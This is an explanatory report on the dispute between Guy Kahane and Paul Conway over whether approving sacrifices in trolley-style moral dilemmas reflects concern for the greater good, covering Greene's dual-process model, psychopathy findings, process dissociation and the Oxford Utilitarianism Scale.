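# Do Sacrificial Judgments Reflect Concern for the Greater Good? The Dispute Between Guy Kahane and Paul Conway

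## How trolley cases became a measure of utilitarian thinking, 2001–2014

A sacrificial dilemma is a hypothetical case in which harming or killing one person would save more people. Psychologists have used such cases to study moral judgment since the early 2000s, and commonly call approval of the sacrifice a "utilitarian judgment". Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, and Paul Conway, a social psychologist, disagree about whether that approval reflects concern for the greater good. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues argued that such judgments do not express an impartial concern for everyone's good. In *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018), Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues replied that the judgments do reflect genuine moral concern, once researchers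 separate two tendencies that the usual scoring combines. Because the word "utilitarian" is itself in dispute, this report uses "pro-sacrificial judgment" for approval of the sacrifice, whatever the reason for it.

### Two theories and two trolleys

Utilitarians hold that we ought always to do what maximises total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, stresses that this makes the theory both maximising and impartial. Doing a fair amount of good is not enough if one could do more, and a stranger's welfare counts for as much as one's own child's. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they bring about the best outcome. They can still care about outcomes, and many agree that saving five people is better than saving one if nobody has to do anything forbidden to save the five.

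In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch but reject the push; *The mismeasure of morals* (Bartels and Pizarro, 2011) cites a rejection rate of up to 90%. A simple utilitarian, the kind psychologists usually have in mind, would flip the switch and also push the stranger.

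Philippa Foot introduced the trolley in 1967 in an article on abortion and the doctrine of double effect, roughly the idea that one may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means. As Kahane points out in his commentary on Conway's essay *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?*, Foot found it obvious that one should turn the trolley, and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who added the footbridge case, thought it clearly wrong to push the man. Philosophers wanted a principle that would account for both verdicts, and did not invent the cases to set utilitarians against deontologists. Thomson's loop case shows why such a principle is hard to find. The side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. That person's death is now a means, as on the footbridge, yet people still tend to approve of turning the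 trolley.

The trolley problem is a puzzle only for people who have already rejected utilitarianism, and Kahane notes that Foot's and Thomson's articles assume that the theory is false. Someone looking for the cases that best divide utilitarians from everyone else might have started with other cases, such as those about whether we must give up much of what we have for distant strangers.

### Greene's dual-process model

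Psychologists began using trolley cases widely after Joshua Greene and colleagues published a brain-imaging study in 2001. Greene wanted to explain why people judge the two cases differently, leaving aside whether they are right to. *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) sets out his dual-process model, in which emotional reactions lead people to reject the sacrifice and deliberate weighing of outcomes leads them to approve it. On this account, the thought of killing someone "up close and personal" triggers a fast, negative emotional reaction, while the thought of flipping a switch triggers little emotion and leaves room for weighing costs and benefits.

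The brain scans fitted this account. People showed more activity in areas linked to emotion, including the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex, when considering "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge. They showed more activity in areas linked to reasoning and control, mainly the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal lobe, when considering "impersonal" ones such as the switch. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than people who rejected it, as one would expect if they had to override a first reaction.

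In 2004 Greene's group studied harder cases. In the crying baby dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all, including the baby, unless its parent smothers it. People disagree about this case and answer slowly, whereas they quickly and unanimously condemn a teenager who kills her unwanted newborn. Hard cases like the crying baby dilemma produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with conflict between responses. When people approved of the killing in these cases, the "cognitive" regions were more active than when they rejected it.

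This evidence was weaker than its early reception suggested. Some dilemmas in the 2001 battery did not set the two theories against each other. One asked whether to murder an annoying architect, which a utilitarian would also condemn. Kahane (2012) adds in *On the Wrong Track* that the difference in response times did not hold up in studies with better controlled cases. In a 2008 experiment, Greene and colleagues gave people a distracting second task. As the model predicts, the task slowed pro-sacrificial answers but not the others. The model also predicts that the task would make pro-sacrificial answers rarer, and it did not. In the model's favor, people with greater working memory capacity approved of more sacrifices.

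Greene used the model to argue that deontological philosophy is largely a rationalisation of emotional reactions, while consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism) is more likely to involve genuine moral reasoning. If so, the psychology casts doubt on deontology as an ethical theory. The argument requires a link between ordinary people's answers and the theories of Kant and Mill, so Greene proposed that the two theories are explicit expressions of two natural patterns of thought. He defined the judgments by their content alone. Approving of the sacrifice is "characteristically" consequentialist because a consequentialist can easily justify it, even if the person who approves is a committed deontologist, such as Thomson, who approves of turning the trolley.

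The label "utilitarian" therefore mattered. If pro-sacrificial judgments come from the same way of thinking that utilitarian philosophers made explicit, discoveries about their source might help us assess the theory. But if they only happen to agree with utilitarianism on one odd sort of case, we would learn only about that sort of case. Kahane accordingly distinguished a modest dual-process model, about trolley-like dilemmas, from a grand one, about utilitarian and deontological judgments in general. Greene meant the grand model, but nearly all the evidence was about trolley-like dilemmas.

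### Who approves of the sacrifice?

Some researchers went further and treated the utilitarian answer as correct and other answers as errors. Bartels and Pizarro asked what kind of people avoid these supposed errors. They gave 208 undergraduates 14 sacrificial dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge cases, along with questionnaires on psychopathy (low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking), Machiavellianism (cynicism and manipulativeness) and the feeling that life has no meaning. Students who approved more of the sacrifices tended to score higher on all three, with correlations of .38 for psychopathy, .35 for Machiavellianism and .21 for meaninglessness. Each correlation remained after controlling for gender and the wish to make a good impression.

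A correlation of .38 leaves about 85% of the variation in answers unaccounted for, so it doesn't describe the typical person who approves of the sacrifice. Greene's faulty dilemmas don't explain the correlation. Kahane and the philosopher Nicholas Shackel had asked other philosophers which items in the 2001 battery really set the two theories against each other. When Bartels and Pizarro kept only the seven of their own cases that passed this test, the correlation with psychopathy was still .30.

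Self-interest may also explain part of the result. In their case-by-case figures, the correlation with psychopathy was strongest, at .33 to .37, in three stories where the sacrifice also saves the respondent's own life. It ranged from .06 to .22 in the five stories where the respondent is in no danger. But self-interest can hardly explain all of the result, since the correlation was .20 in the footbridge case, where the respondent gains nothing from the sacrifice.

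Bartels and Pizarro argued that people may approve of the sacrifice either out of concern for others or because the thought of killing someone does not trouble them much, and that the measure does not distinguish between these motives. A man who found the idea of pushing someone off a bridge appealing in itself would get the same score as a devoted philanthropist. They did not suggest that most utilitarians are callous, and they accepted that the character of a theory's supporters cannot show the theory to be false.

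Kahane's objection is broader because it also applies to perfectly decent people who approve of the push. Approving of the push means at most rejecting one rule against harm, and everybody rejects some deontological rules. Liberals, for example, reject rules about purity, and socialists reject rules about property. Utilitarians are distinctive because they reject all such constraints on maximising the good, a point Kahane had made earlier with Shackel. Someone who would push the stranger may still think it wrong to lie for a good cause.

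The judgment itself also differs from a utilitarian's. A utilitarian must hold that we are required to push. But Kahane reports that when researchers let people distinguish what is required from what is merely permitted, the minority who accept the push almost always call it permissible. They probably think that there is reason to reduce harm and that five deaths are worse than one, so we may sacrifice one person to save five. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to maximise well-being impartially, and its conclusion is incompatible with utilitarianism because it treats saving the five as optional.

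Kahane proposed that the extra mental effort reflects the overcoming of a strong intuition, whichever theory that intuition favours. For example, most people find it obvious that one should lie to prevent a murder, so Kant's insistence on honesty is a deontological judgment that goes against intuition. Kahane's *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* (2014) describes a brain-imaging study that he and colleagues designed to distinguish between the two explanations. They had 18 independent judges answer a range of dilemmas without reflection, and counted an answer as intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. Intuitive judgments had similar neural correlates whether they were utilitarian or deontological, and the same was true of counterintuitive ones.

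Greene's definition weakens part of this critique. If "utilitarian" only means "easy to justify on utilitarian grounds", the approver's actual reasons don't matter and the label is harmless. But the label then can't support an argument about utilitarianism without the further claim about shared psychological roots, which Kahane denied.

### Separating the two tendencies

The psychopathy result also exposed a problem with the scoring. Researchers conventionally score people by the share of sacrifices they approve, which puts utilitarian and deontological responding at opposite ends of one scale. Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that a high score can come from strong concern about outcomes, weak concern about causing harm, or both. The dual-process model implies the same ambiguity, since it treats each answer as the product of two competing forces.

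Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, addressed the problem with process dissociation, a technique from memory research. They wrote ten dilemmas in two versions each. In the incongruent version, harm produces the better outcome, so the utilitarian tendency favours it and the deontological tendency opposes it. In the congruent version, harm does not produce the better outcome, so both tendencies oppose it.

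*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) reproduces one pair, about a driver who cannot brake in time. A young mother carrying a child has fallen in front of the car. In the incongruent version, the driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. In the congruent version, the driver would have to swerve into a group of children instead. Other pairs keep the same victim but reduce the benefit. In the congruent crying baby case, smothering the baby saves the townspeople from hard labour rather than death.

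The method then assumes a small tree of possibilities. With probability U, the tendency to choose the better outcome settles a person's answer. That person rejects harm in the congruent case and accepts it in the incongruent one. With probability 1 − U it does not settle the answer, and a second tendency, to reject harm whatever the outcome, may do so with probability D. The person then rejects harm in both versions. If neither tendency operates, the person accepts harm in both. Adding up the branches that end in rejection gives

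P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U alone, and dividing the second line by 1 − U isolates D:

U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)

D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

An invented example shows what the extra dilemmas add. Two people each reject 40% of the incongruent sacrifices but differ on the congruent ones.

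| | Rejects harm, incongruent | Rejects harm, congruent | U | D | Conventional score (sacrifices approved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 90% | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 60% |
| Second person | 40% | 50% | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44 | 60% |

The first person almost never accepts harm unless it brings about the better outcome, while the second accepts half of the harms that do not bring it about. Conventional analysis nevertheless treats the two people as the same. The first is higher on both parameters, which a single scale cannot represent because moving towards one end means moving away from the other.

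The first experiments suggested that the two parameters measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered U but not D, and that a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised D but not U. This gave the dual-process model some of the support that Greene's own distraction experiment had not provided. In his doctoral thesis, *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, Conway also reported early evidence that callous people approve of more sacrifices because their D is low, a result that became central to the 2018 reply.

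Both parameters summarize people's answers, however, and neither measures a motive directly. D is harder to interpret than U. Ludwig and colleagues note evidence that D reflects conscious thought about moral rules as well as emotional aversion to harm. Gawronski and Ng object that refusing harm in these dilemmas always means doing nothing, so a person who is simply reluctant to act will also score high on D. A high U shows only that someone's answers follow the better outcome. That person may care about everyone equally, or may hold the ordinary view that in an emergency one should save more lives rather than fewer, at least when someone else is sacrificed.

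## The 2015 studies and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

In the four studies of their 2015 paper, Kahane and colleagues asked people about other moral questions to test whether those who approve of a sacrifice care about everyone equally. They reasoned that if pro-sacrificial judgments express impartial concern for everyone's good, people who make more of them should also show more of this concern elsewhere, for instance in what they think we owe to distant strangers. If the judgments come only from a weaker aversion to harming people, they should be unrelated to impartial concern elsewhere. If they come from a general callousness, the relationship should be negative.

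Kahane's group argued that if the willingness to push the stranger off the footbridge reflects concern for the greater good, people who would push him should be more inclined than others to think that we should give some of our money away. The group did not expect ordinary people to hold a utilitarian theory or to conclude that we must give most of it away. By "concern" they meant a view about what we ought to do. They also counted generous behaviour as evidence, since people who give a great deal to charity are unlikely to think that giving is wrong.

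### Four online studies

All participants were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They read "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge case and rated how wrong sacrificing someone would be. In the first three studies, they also said whether one should make the sacrifice.

In Study 1, 194 people judged four dilemmas and six cases of business wrongdoing, such as an underpaid executive padding an expense account by $3,000 a year. Those who approved of more sacrifices scored higher on primary psychopathy (r = .29) and were more lenient about the wrongdoing (r = .25). Tolerance of violence alone would not explain the leniency, because the business cases involve no violence. Callousness explains part of the link between leniency and support for sacrifice. With psychopathy held constant, lenient people still rated the sacrifices as somewhat less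 wrong (r = .16), but they were no longer significantly more likely to approve of them.

Kahane and colleagues recognized that a real utilitarian might also care little for conventional rules about fairness and property, so leniency about expenses does not rule out a concern for the greater good. In Study 2 they therefore looked for attitudes that a utilitarian should clearly have. They asked 283 people to imagine receiving a $100 bonus and to say how much they would give to a charity for people in poor countries, with the employer doubling the gift. People who approved of more sacrifices said they would give slightly less (r = −.12). With psychopathy held constant, the correlation shrank to −.07 and was no longer significant.

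The same people agreed slightly more with rational egoism, the view that an action is rational only if it serves one's own interest (r = .16). They did not agree more with ethical egoism, the view that an action is morally right only if it serves one's own interest. They also did not identify more with humanity as a whole (r = −.10, not significant).

In half of the eight dilemmas in Study 2, the sacrifice would save the respondent's own life as well as other people's. Participants approved of these sacrifices more often than of the others, although an impartial judge would give no extra weight to his own life. People high in psychopathy also said they were more likely to carry out the sacrifice when they stood to benefit, while people low in psychopathy showed no such difference. Kahane's group concluded that callous people's moral judgments are highly responsive to self-interest. Their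 data support a weaker claim, because the effect of self-interest differed significantly between the two groups only for what people predicted they would do, and not for approval or ratings of wrongness.

The self-serving cases also account for most of the negative results in Study 2. Approval of those cases correlated at −.18 with the hypothetical donation and at .19 with rational egoism. For sacrifices that benefit only other people, the correlations were −.04 and .09, neither significant. When the researchers repeated the donation question in Study 3, using only sacrifices for others, they again found no link. So the evidence that approvers are less generous than other people comes largely from cases in which the killing also saves the person who approves of it, but the evidence that they are no more generous does not depend on those cases.

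In Study 3, 190 people gave their views on four real questions that utilitarians have written about:

- whether well-off people in the West must help the poor abroad
- whether greater need abroad comes before lesser need at home
- whether we should make sacrifices for future generations
- whether it is wrong not to give money to help children in poor countries

People who took the utilitarian side on one question tended to take it on the others, and they offered more of the hypothetical bonus (r = .49). But their views had no relation to how wrong they found the sacrifices (r = −.03).

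A person with utilitarian leanings might still reject duties of aid because he thinks aid does not work. Kahane and colleagues therefore wrote seven "greater good" vignettes for Study 4, which state that the more impartial choice does more good. In one, a man can save either his own mother or an important peace negotiator. In another, a donor can save one life in his own country or several abroad. The 232 participants rated how wrong it would be to choose the less impartial option. These ratings were also unrelated to their ratings of the sacrifices (r = −.04).

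Participants in Study 4 could also give real money to charity from a bonus of up to one dollar. They gave 36 cents on average, and 41% gave nothing. The amount they gave was not significantly related to their judgments about sacrifice.

### How much the missing links show

The correlations the researchers found are small. Even psychopathy in Study 1 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in answers, and hypothetical donations account for under 2%. In Study 3, psychopathy was unrelated to how wrong people found the sacrifices (r = −.05), which surprised the researchers.

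The real donations fit least well, since they were unrelated to psychopathy and even to the "greater good" vignettes, several of which are about donating. Kahane and colleagues suggested that people may not act on their moral views, that the sum may have seemed too small to matter, or that too many people gave nothing for differences to show. Each of these is possible, but if the measure could not identify people who endorse impartial giving, it cannot show that people who approve of sacrifices lack impartial concern. The researchers nevertheless cited the lack of a link between sacrificial judgments and small donations as evidence for their conclusion.

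Some of the vignettes in Study 4 are about giving up one's own comforts and others about favouring family or country. People who found the sacrifices in the dilemmas less wrong were, however, slightly more opposed to favouring family or country (r = .16), as one would expect of a utilitarian. Kahane's group attributed this to callous people's weak attachments, because the correlation was no longer significant once they controlled for psychopathy. But it only fell to .11, so weak attachments may not be the whole explanation.

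The main finding is the absence of a correlation, which can also result from too small a sample. Kahane and colleagues replied that they had used many measures and samples large enough to reveal links with antisocial traits. They thought a robust association with impartial concern "extremely unlikely". That judgment is fair for a strong association. For a correlation of .04 among 232 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.09 to .17. The study therefore rules out a close connection between the two kinds of judgment but not a weak one, about as large as some of the correlations with selfish attitudes that the paper relies on.

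A critic could also object that correlations between different situations do not show why people approve of a sacrifice. Someone might reason impartially about the trolley but not about charity. Kahane's group answered that psychologists who speak of a "utilitarian bias" mean something general, and reasoning confined to trolleys is not. They also cited evidence from the dilemmas themselves. Besides the effect of self-interest, earlier studies had found that people's answers depend on whether the victims are compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers, and black or white. Impartial concern for everyone's good would not produce these differences.

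Kahane and his colleagues think most people who approve of a sacrifice are following the ordinary thought that it is better to save more lives. Someone can believe this without being willing to kill 50 people to save 51. Callous people may reach the same verdict because the rule against harming others matters little to them, and choosing to save more lives at least resembles the cost-benefit reasoning they apply to their own interests. But the ordinary thought is still a moral one, so the 2015 argument leaves open the possibility that many people who approve of a sacrifice do so out of real concern for those they would save.

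### A scale with two dimensions

Kahane and colleagues also suggested that accepting harm for a good end and caring about everyone equally might conflict in ordinary people. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two attitudes separately. They submitted the article to *Psychological Review* in October 2016, and it appeared online on 21 December 2017 and in print in 2018. Conway and colleagues published their reply to the 2015 studies later in 2018, so the scale was not a response to that reply.

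The team began with more than 200 items from earlier research, most of them variants of the switch and footbridge cases. They added statements from the philosophical literature to cover the rest of utilitarianism, and cut the collection to 94. Eleven moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer and opponents of the theory, then judged how well each statement separates utilitarians from other people. After this review, 77 statements remained, and 960 online participants rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

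Factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer alike, produced four groups. Kahane and colleagues kept two, which they called impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. The third group was about rejecting traditional morality, such as absolute rules and strict sexual norms, and the fourth was about lying and breaking promises. They dropped the fourth because few people think that one may never lie, and because its items did not fit together well. They dropped the third because many people who are not utilitarians, including libertarians and modern Kantians, also reject traditional morality. Dropping it also improved the model's statistical fit from .91 with three groups to .97 with two, on an index where 1 is perfect and the team required at least .95.

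The scale's division into two parts is partly a philosophical choice. Utilitarianism also rejects absolute rules about honesty and sex, yet ordinary people's attitudes to those rules formed separate groups. This supports the broader claim that ordinary people's attitudes to the different parts of utilitarianism are separate, and there may be more than two such parts.

The final scale has nine items. Five measure impartial beneficence. One is the claim that it is "just as wrong to fail to help someone" as to harm them actively. The others are about giving up a leg to save a life, donating a kidney, giving away money one does not need, and caring equally about everyone on the planet. The remaining four items measure instrumental harm. One is the claim that "Sometimes it is morally necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage" if this saves more people overall. The other three are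 about harming an innocent person to help several others, torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb, and temporary political oppression for the general welfare.

Scores on the two subscales were almost unrelated. The correlation was .04 among the first 960 participants and .14 in a new sample of 282, where the two-part structure again fitted well. The new sample also answered other questionnaires and dilemmas:

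| Measure | Correlation with impartial beneficence | Correlation with instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern (sympathy for others) | .33 | −.16 |
| Primary psychopathy | not significant | .30 |
| Identification with all humanity | .33 | −.19 |
| Hypothetical donation from a $100 bonus | .40 | .03 |
| Impartial answers to "greater good" vignettes | .50 | .07 |
| Rating sacrifices in dilemmas as less wrong | .21 | .32 |

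More sympathetic people thus scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people higher in psychopathy scored higher only on instrumental harm. Kahane and colleagues argue that sacrificial dilemmas measure little besides attitudes to instrumental harm, and that this is why researchers had kept finding a link between "utilitarian" judgment and callousness. Some of the other correlations are less informative. People who score high on impartial beneficence offer more to charity, for example, but this is unsurprising because three of the five beneficence items are about giving something up for other people.

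The last row of the table fits poorly with the 2015 conclusion. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence also found the sacrifices less wrong, and this correlation was not significantly weaker than the one for instrumental harm. Kahane and colleagues called the result "somewhat puzzling" and wondered whether wording was responsible, since the dilemmas were now about what a character should do, while earlier ones had been about what "you" should do. But participants in Study 4 of 2015 had already rated how wrong it would be "for Charlie" to push the stranger, so wording cannot explain the difference from that study. The team accepted that some pro-sacrificial judgments may reflect a broader impartial outlook, a more moderate position than they took in 2015.

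### Philosophers and ordinary people

Kahane and colleagues justified putting two nearly independent attitudes on one scale by arguing that utilitarianism combines them. They predicted that the attitudes would be correlated in people who had studied the theory. To test this, they invited members of ethics centres and mailing lists to take part. They chose some groups that lean towards utilitarianism, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some that lean against it, such as the Anscombe Bioethics Centre. The 81 participants had worked in moral philosophy for about eight years on average, though just over half were still graduate students.

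Among them, the two subscales correlated at .75, and the more utilitarian they considered themselves, the higher they scored on both. Inviting groups from opposite sides of the debate probably raised the correlation by bringing in more people who accept or reject the whole theory and fewer with mixed views. Still, .75 is much higher than the .14 found among ordinary people.

Philosophical training may have produced the connection. A person moved by sympathy might start with impartial beneficence and come to accept instrumental harm for the sake of consistency, while a less sympathetic person might do the reverse. Alternatively, people who already hold both attitudes may be more drawn to moral philosophy. The correlation was about as high among the graduate students (.74) as among more senior philosophers (.78), so if training is responsible, most of its effect must occur early.

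The team called their account the two-dimensional model. It divides utilitarian thinking itself into two parts, whereas Greene's dual-process model contrasts utilitarian judgment with deontological judgment. Kahane and colleagues illustrate the difference by imagining a psychopath who would readily push the stranger and a woman who gives most of her money to the poor and has donated a kidney to a stranger, but recoils from the push. Researchers who rely on sacrificial dilemmas would call the psychopath strongly utilitarian and the donor strongly deontological. On the Oxford scale, each would score high on one dimension and low on the other.

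Kahane and colleagues called Conway and Gawronski's process dissociation a significant advance, but denied that its U parameter measures impartial beneficence. In a typical dilemma, everyone at risk is a nearby stranger and the person deciding gives up nothing, so preferring to save five people over one shows neither self-sacrifice nor equal concern for people far away.

They conceded that callous people who approve of sacrifices are more utilitarian than others in one respect, provided that these people accept harm only when it leads to a better outcome. The team thought it unlikely that most people with mild antisocial traits would accept harm whatever its consequences. Yet in their own data, people who scored higher on instrumental harm tended to be less concerned to protect the environment for future generations (r = −.21), and the team suggested that the subscale may partly measure a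 general indifference to harm. Settling the question requires congruent dilemmas, in which harm does not bring about the better outcome.

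## Conway and Greene's reply of 2018

In 2018 Conway, Greene and colleagues replied to the 2015 studies, using congruent as well as incongruent dilemmas. They argued that the two sides mean different things by "utilitarian judgment". They also ran seven studies, two of philosophers and five of ordinary people, and concluded that callous people approve of more sacrifices because they object less to harm, and that ordinary people's approval also reflects a concern to minimise harm.

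If a judgment counts as utilitarian whatever its motive, Kahane's group cannot refute the label by showing that the motive is callousness. But the same definition gives no reason to think that people who approve of the sacrifice care about anyone. The claim in the reply's title, that these judgments "do reflect concern for the greater good", therefore depends on the studies.

### Five senses of "utilitarian judgment"

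Conway and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a judgment can be utilitarian. Everett and Kahane (2020), in *Switching Tracks?*, summarise the levels, and someone who approves of pushing the stranger off the footbridge would meet them as follows:

| Level | A judgment is utilitarian if | The person who approves of the push meets this if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it agrees with the theory | she approves, whatever her reason |
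| 2 | it comes from weighing total benefit | she compared five deaths with one and chose the smaller loss |
| 3 | it comes from concern for the greater good in this situation | she cares about the people in danger and wants as few as possible to die |
| 4 | it comes from a general concern for the greater good | the same concern guides her elsewhere, for instance on aid to distant strangers |
| 5 | it comes from applying utilitarian theory | she reasoned from the principle that we ought to maximise total well-being |

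Someone who feels nothing at the thought of pushing a man to his death, and so sees no reason not to, is at level 1 only. Someone who treats the case as an arithmetic puzzle reaches level 2 without caring about anyone involved. At level 3 she wants to spare as many of the six people as she can, but she may think that giving to charity is optional. A student could apply the theory correctly in an exam without caring about the greater good, so level 5 does not simply add something to level 4.

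Conway and colleagues use "utilitarian" at level 1. Following Greene's definition by content, they call a judgment utilitarian because it favours the greater good, regardless of the person's motives or philosophical commitments. In a later exchange with Kahane in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway compares the judgment to choosing a home, since a house is still a house whatever someone's reason for picking it. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, a later paper on dilemmas and belief in a just world, uses the word the same way, with a warning that the psychology behind such decisions may be very different from what philosophers describe. Even level 1 has to be read slightly loosely, because most people who accept the push call it permissible but not required.

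In 2015 Kahane and colleagues tested for level 4, since they looked for the same concern in other situations. Everett and Kahane think that few laypeople, if any, consciously apply utilitarian principles (level 5), and Conway agrees.

Both titles can therefore be true of someone at level 3. The full title of the 2015 paper denies that the judgments reflect "impartial concern for the greater good", while the 2018 title affirms "concern for the greater good" and leaves out "impartial".

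The two sides disagreed about a question of fact as well as a word, since they gave different answers to whether people who approve of the sacrifice care about those in danger. Kahane's group had proposed that approval comes largely from a reduced aversion to harming others, and a person who approves only for that reason is not at level 3.

### What philosophers' answers show

Studies 1a and 1b were about philosophers. Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, and Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, surveyed 273 people with an M.A. or Ph.D. in philosophy about their philosophical leanings and sacrificial dilemmas. Those who identified as consequentialists approved of sacrifices more often than deontologists, and more often than virtue ethicists, who judge conduct by the character it expresses. In two later studies that recruited philosophers, Nick Byrd found that those who favoured consequentialism over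 deontology were more likely to turn the trolley in the switch case.

This settles one doubt about the label by showing that trolley cases do separate utilitarians from deontologists among trained philosophers, though imperfectly, since Thomson was not a utilitarian and still approved of turning the trolley. The doubt arises because Foot and Thomson designed the cases for another purpose.

It does not follow that ordinary people who approve do so for utilitarian reasons. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 1,000 are utilitarians, and that 18 of them would push the stranger, as would 196 of the other 980. Utilitarians are then far more likely than others to push (90% against 20%), yet fewer than one in ten of those who push are utilitarians.

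Conway himself has since called the inference from philosophers to laypeople a "non sequitur". He objects that it assumes both groups approve for the same reasons, and that abstract principles are the only reasons anyone could have. It also reverses the argument. We may call a judgment utilitarian because it agrees with utilitarian philosophy, but people can make that judgment without adhering to the philosophy.

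The philosophers' motives are also uncertain. A philosopher may approve of the push because her theory requires it, or she may have adopted the theory because she already found such sacrifices acceptable. Byrd, commenting on Conway's essay, suspects that philosophers usually start from intuitions about cases and then build principles to fit them. Conway and colleagues conclude that sacrificial judgments reflect genuine moral concern in philosophers as well as in ordinary people, but a link between a philosopher's theory and her verdict does not by itself show that concern for others motivates either.

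Kahane and colleagues surveyed philosophers for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and found, as Cushman and Schwitzgebel had, that the more utilitarian philosophers were more willing to accept instrumental harm. But Kahane's group also asked about impartial beneficence, support for which was closely associated with acceptance of instrumental harm among philosophers and hardly at all among laypeople. A philosopher who accepts instrumental harm is thus likely to accept the demanding, impartial part of utilitarianism too, while we can infer little from the same attitude in a layperson about the rest of her moral outlook.

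Cushman and Schwitzgebel's participants all held a graduate degree in philosophy, whereas just over half of the Oxford sample were still graduate students. The way Kahane's group recruited philosophers probably widened the gap between them and laypeople, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. That is a good reason not to treat philosophers as a guide to what other people mean when they give the same answer.

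### Callousness and concern in Studies 2–6

In Studies 2–6, Conway and colleagues returned to laypeople and scored their answers in two ways. Using conventional analysis, they replicated many of the main 2015 findings. The two sides therefore agree that people with antisocial traits approve of more sacrifices. Conway and colleagues then used process dissociation to estimate U (the tendency to choose the better outcome) and D (the tendency to reject harm whatever the outcome) separately.

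The congruent dilemmas, in which harm does not bring about the better outcome, help to distinguish two kinds of people who approve of sacrificial harm. Those who do not mind killing may accept harm in these dilemmas too, whereas those who want as few people as possible to die will not.

Conway and colleagues found that people with more antisocial traits had a lower D but not a higher U. In his later essay, Conway reports that their U is also lower, though by less than their D. Conventional scoring cannot show this. The invented figures below, for a callous person, a morally committed person and a typical person, show why.

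| | U | D | Harm accepted when it brings the better outcome | Harm accepted when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | .20 | .60 | 52% | 32% |
| Callous person | .15 | .40 | 66% | 51% |
| Morally committed person | .40 | .80 | 52% | 12% |

Conventional analysis uses only the fourth column, where the callous person looks the most utilitarian of the three. The last column shows that he also accepts half of the harms that do not produce the better outcome. He approves of more sacrifices because he accepts more harm of every kind, and his answers depend less on the outcome than the typical person's.

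Conway writes that highly psychopathic people will eagerly do harm if they have even the "flimsiest reason" for it. This overstates what their lower U means. Their answers depend less on outcomes than other people's do, but may still depend on them. The callous person in the table, for example, accepts harm more often when it brings about the better outcome.

The lower D is also better established than the lower U. Gawronski and Ng review studies that used the CNI model, a later method that estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. They describe the link between psychopathy and weaker sensitivity to norms as very robust. Several studies also linked psychopathy to weaker sensitivity to consequences, but others, including studies of Chinese university students and of American and British online workers, did not. Skovgaard-Olsen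 and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, take the CNI results to suggest that people with mild psychopathic traits are less restrained about sacrificing a life and tend to care less whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

This counts somewhat against Kahane's group, who had thought it unlikely that most mildly antisocial people would accept harm whatever its consequences. But the 2018 result supports them on the main point about callousness. They had suggested in 2015 that callous people approve because they are less averse to harm, and if that is right, we would expect a low D. Conway complains that researchers, including Kahane's group, have misread the psychopathy findings as "increased utilitarianism" among antisocial people. The complaint is misplaced in their case, since they put "utilitarian" in quotation marks and argued that these judgments do not deserve the name.

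The reply does weaken the 2015 argument as it applies to people whose approval comes from a high U. If psychopathy goes with approval because it lowers D, we cannot infer anything about these people from the correlation between psychopathy and approval. They might be as caring as anyone, or more so.

To find out, Conway and colleagues looked at people who care deeply about morality. Some scored high on moral identity, meaning that being a moral person matters to how they see themselves. Others had a strong moral conviction that harm is wrong. Both traits went with a higher D and a higher U. On a conventional measure, these two effects work in opposite directions and largely cancel. In the table, for example, the morally committed person approves of exactly as many sacrifices as the typical person. Conway and Gawronski had also obtained the moral identity findings in 2013, and Everett and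 Kahane accept this account of them.

Conway thinks such people face a dilemma because they want both to avoid harming anyone and to bring about the best outcome. He asks readers to imagine the administrator of a hospital overwhelmed by COVID, who must decide which patients to sacrifice for others. An administrator with a strong moral identity would struggle with the decision, while one high in psychopathy would be largely indifferent. Both might make the same choice, so a researcher who recorded only their choices would miss the difference.

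The link between moral traits and U is the main support for the claim in the reply's title. If U measured only coldness or skill at arithmetic, it would be hard to see why people who care about being moral should score higher on it. But a person can want to be moral without caring much about other people's welfare. People with a strong moral identity may also read the dilemmas more carefully, and that alone would raise their U, because someone who clicks at random rejects about half of the harms in each version and gets a U near zero. The result for moral conviction is more direct evidence of concern, because anyone who believes that harm is wrong has an obvious reason to want less of it.

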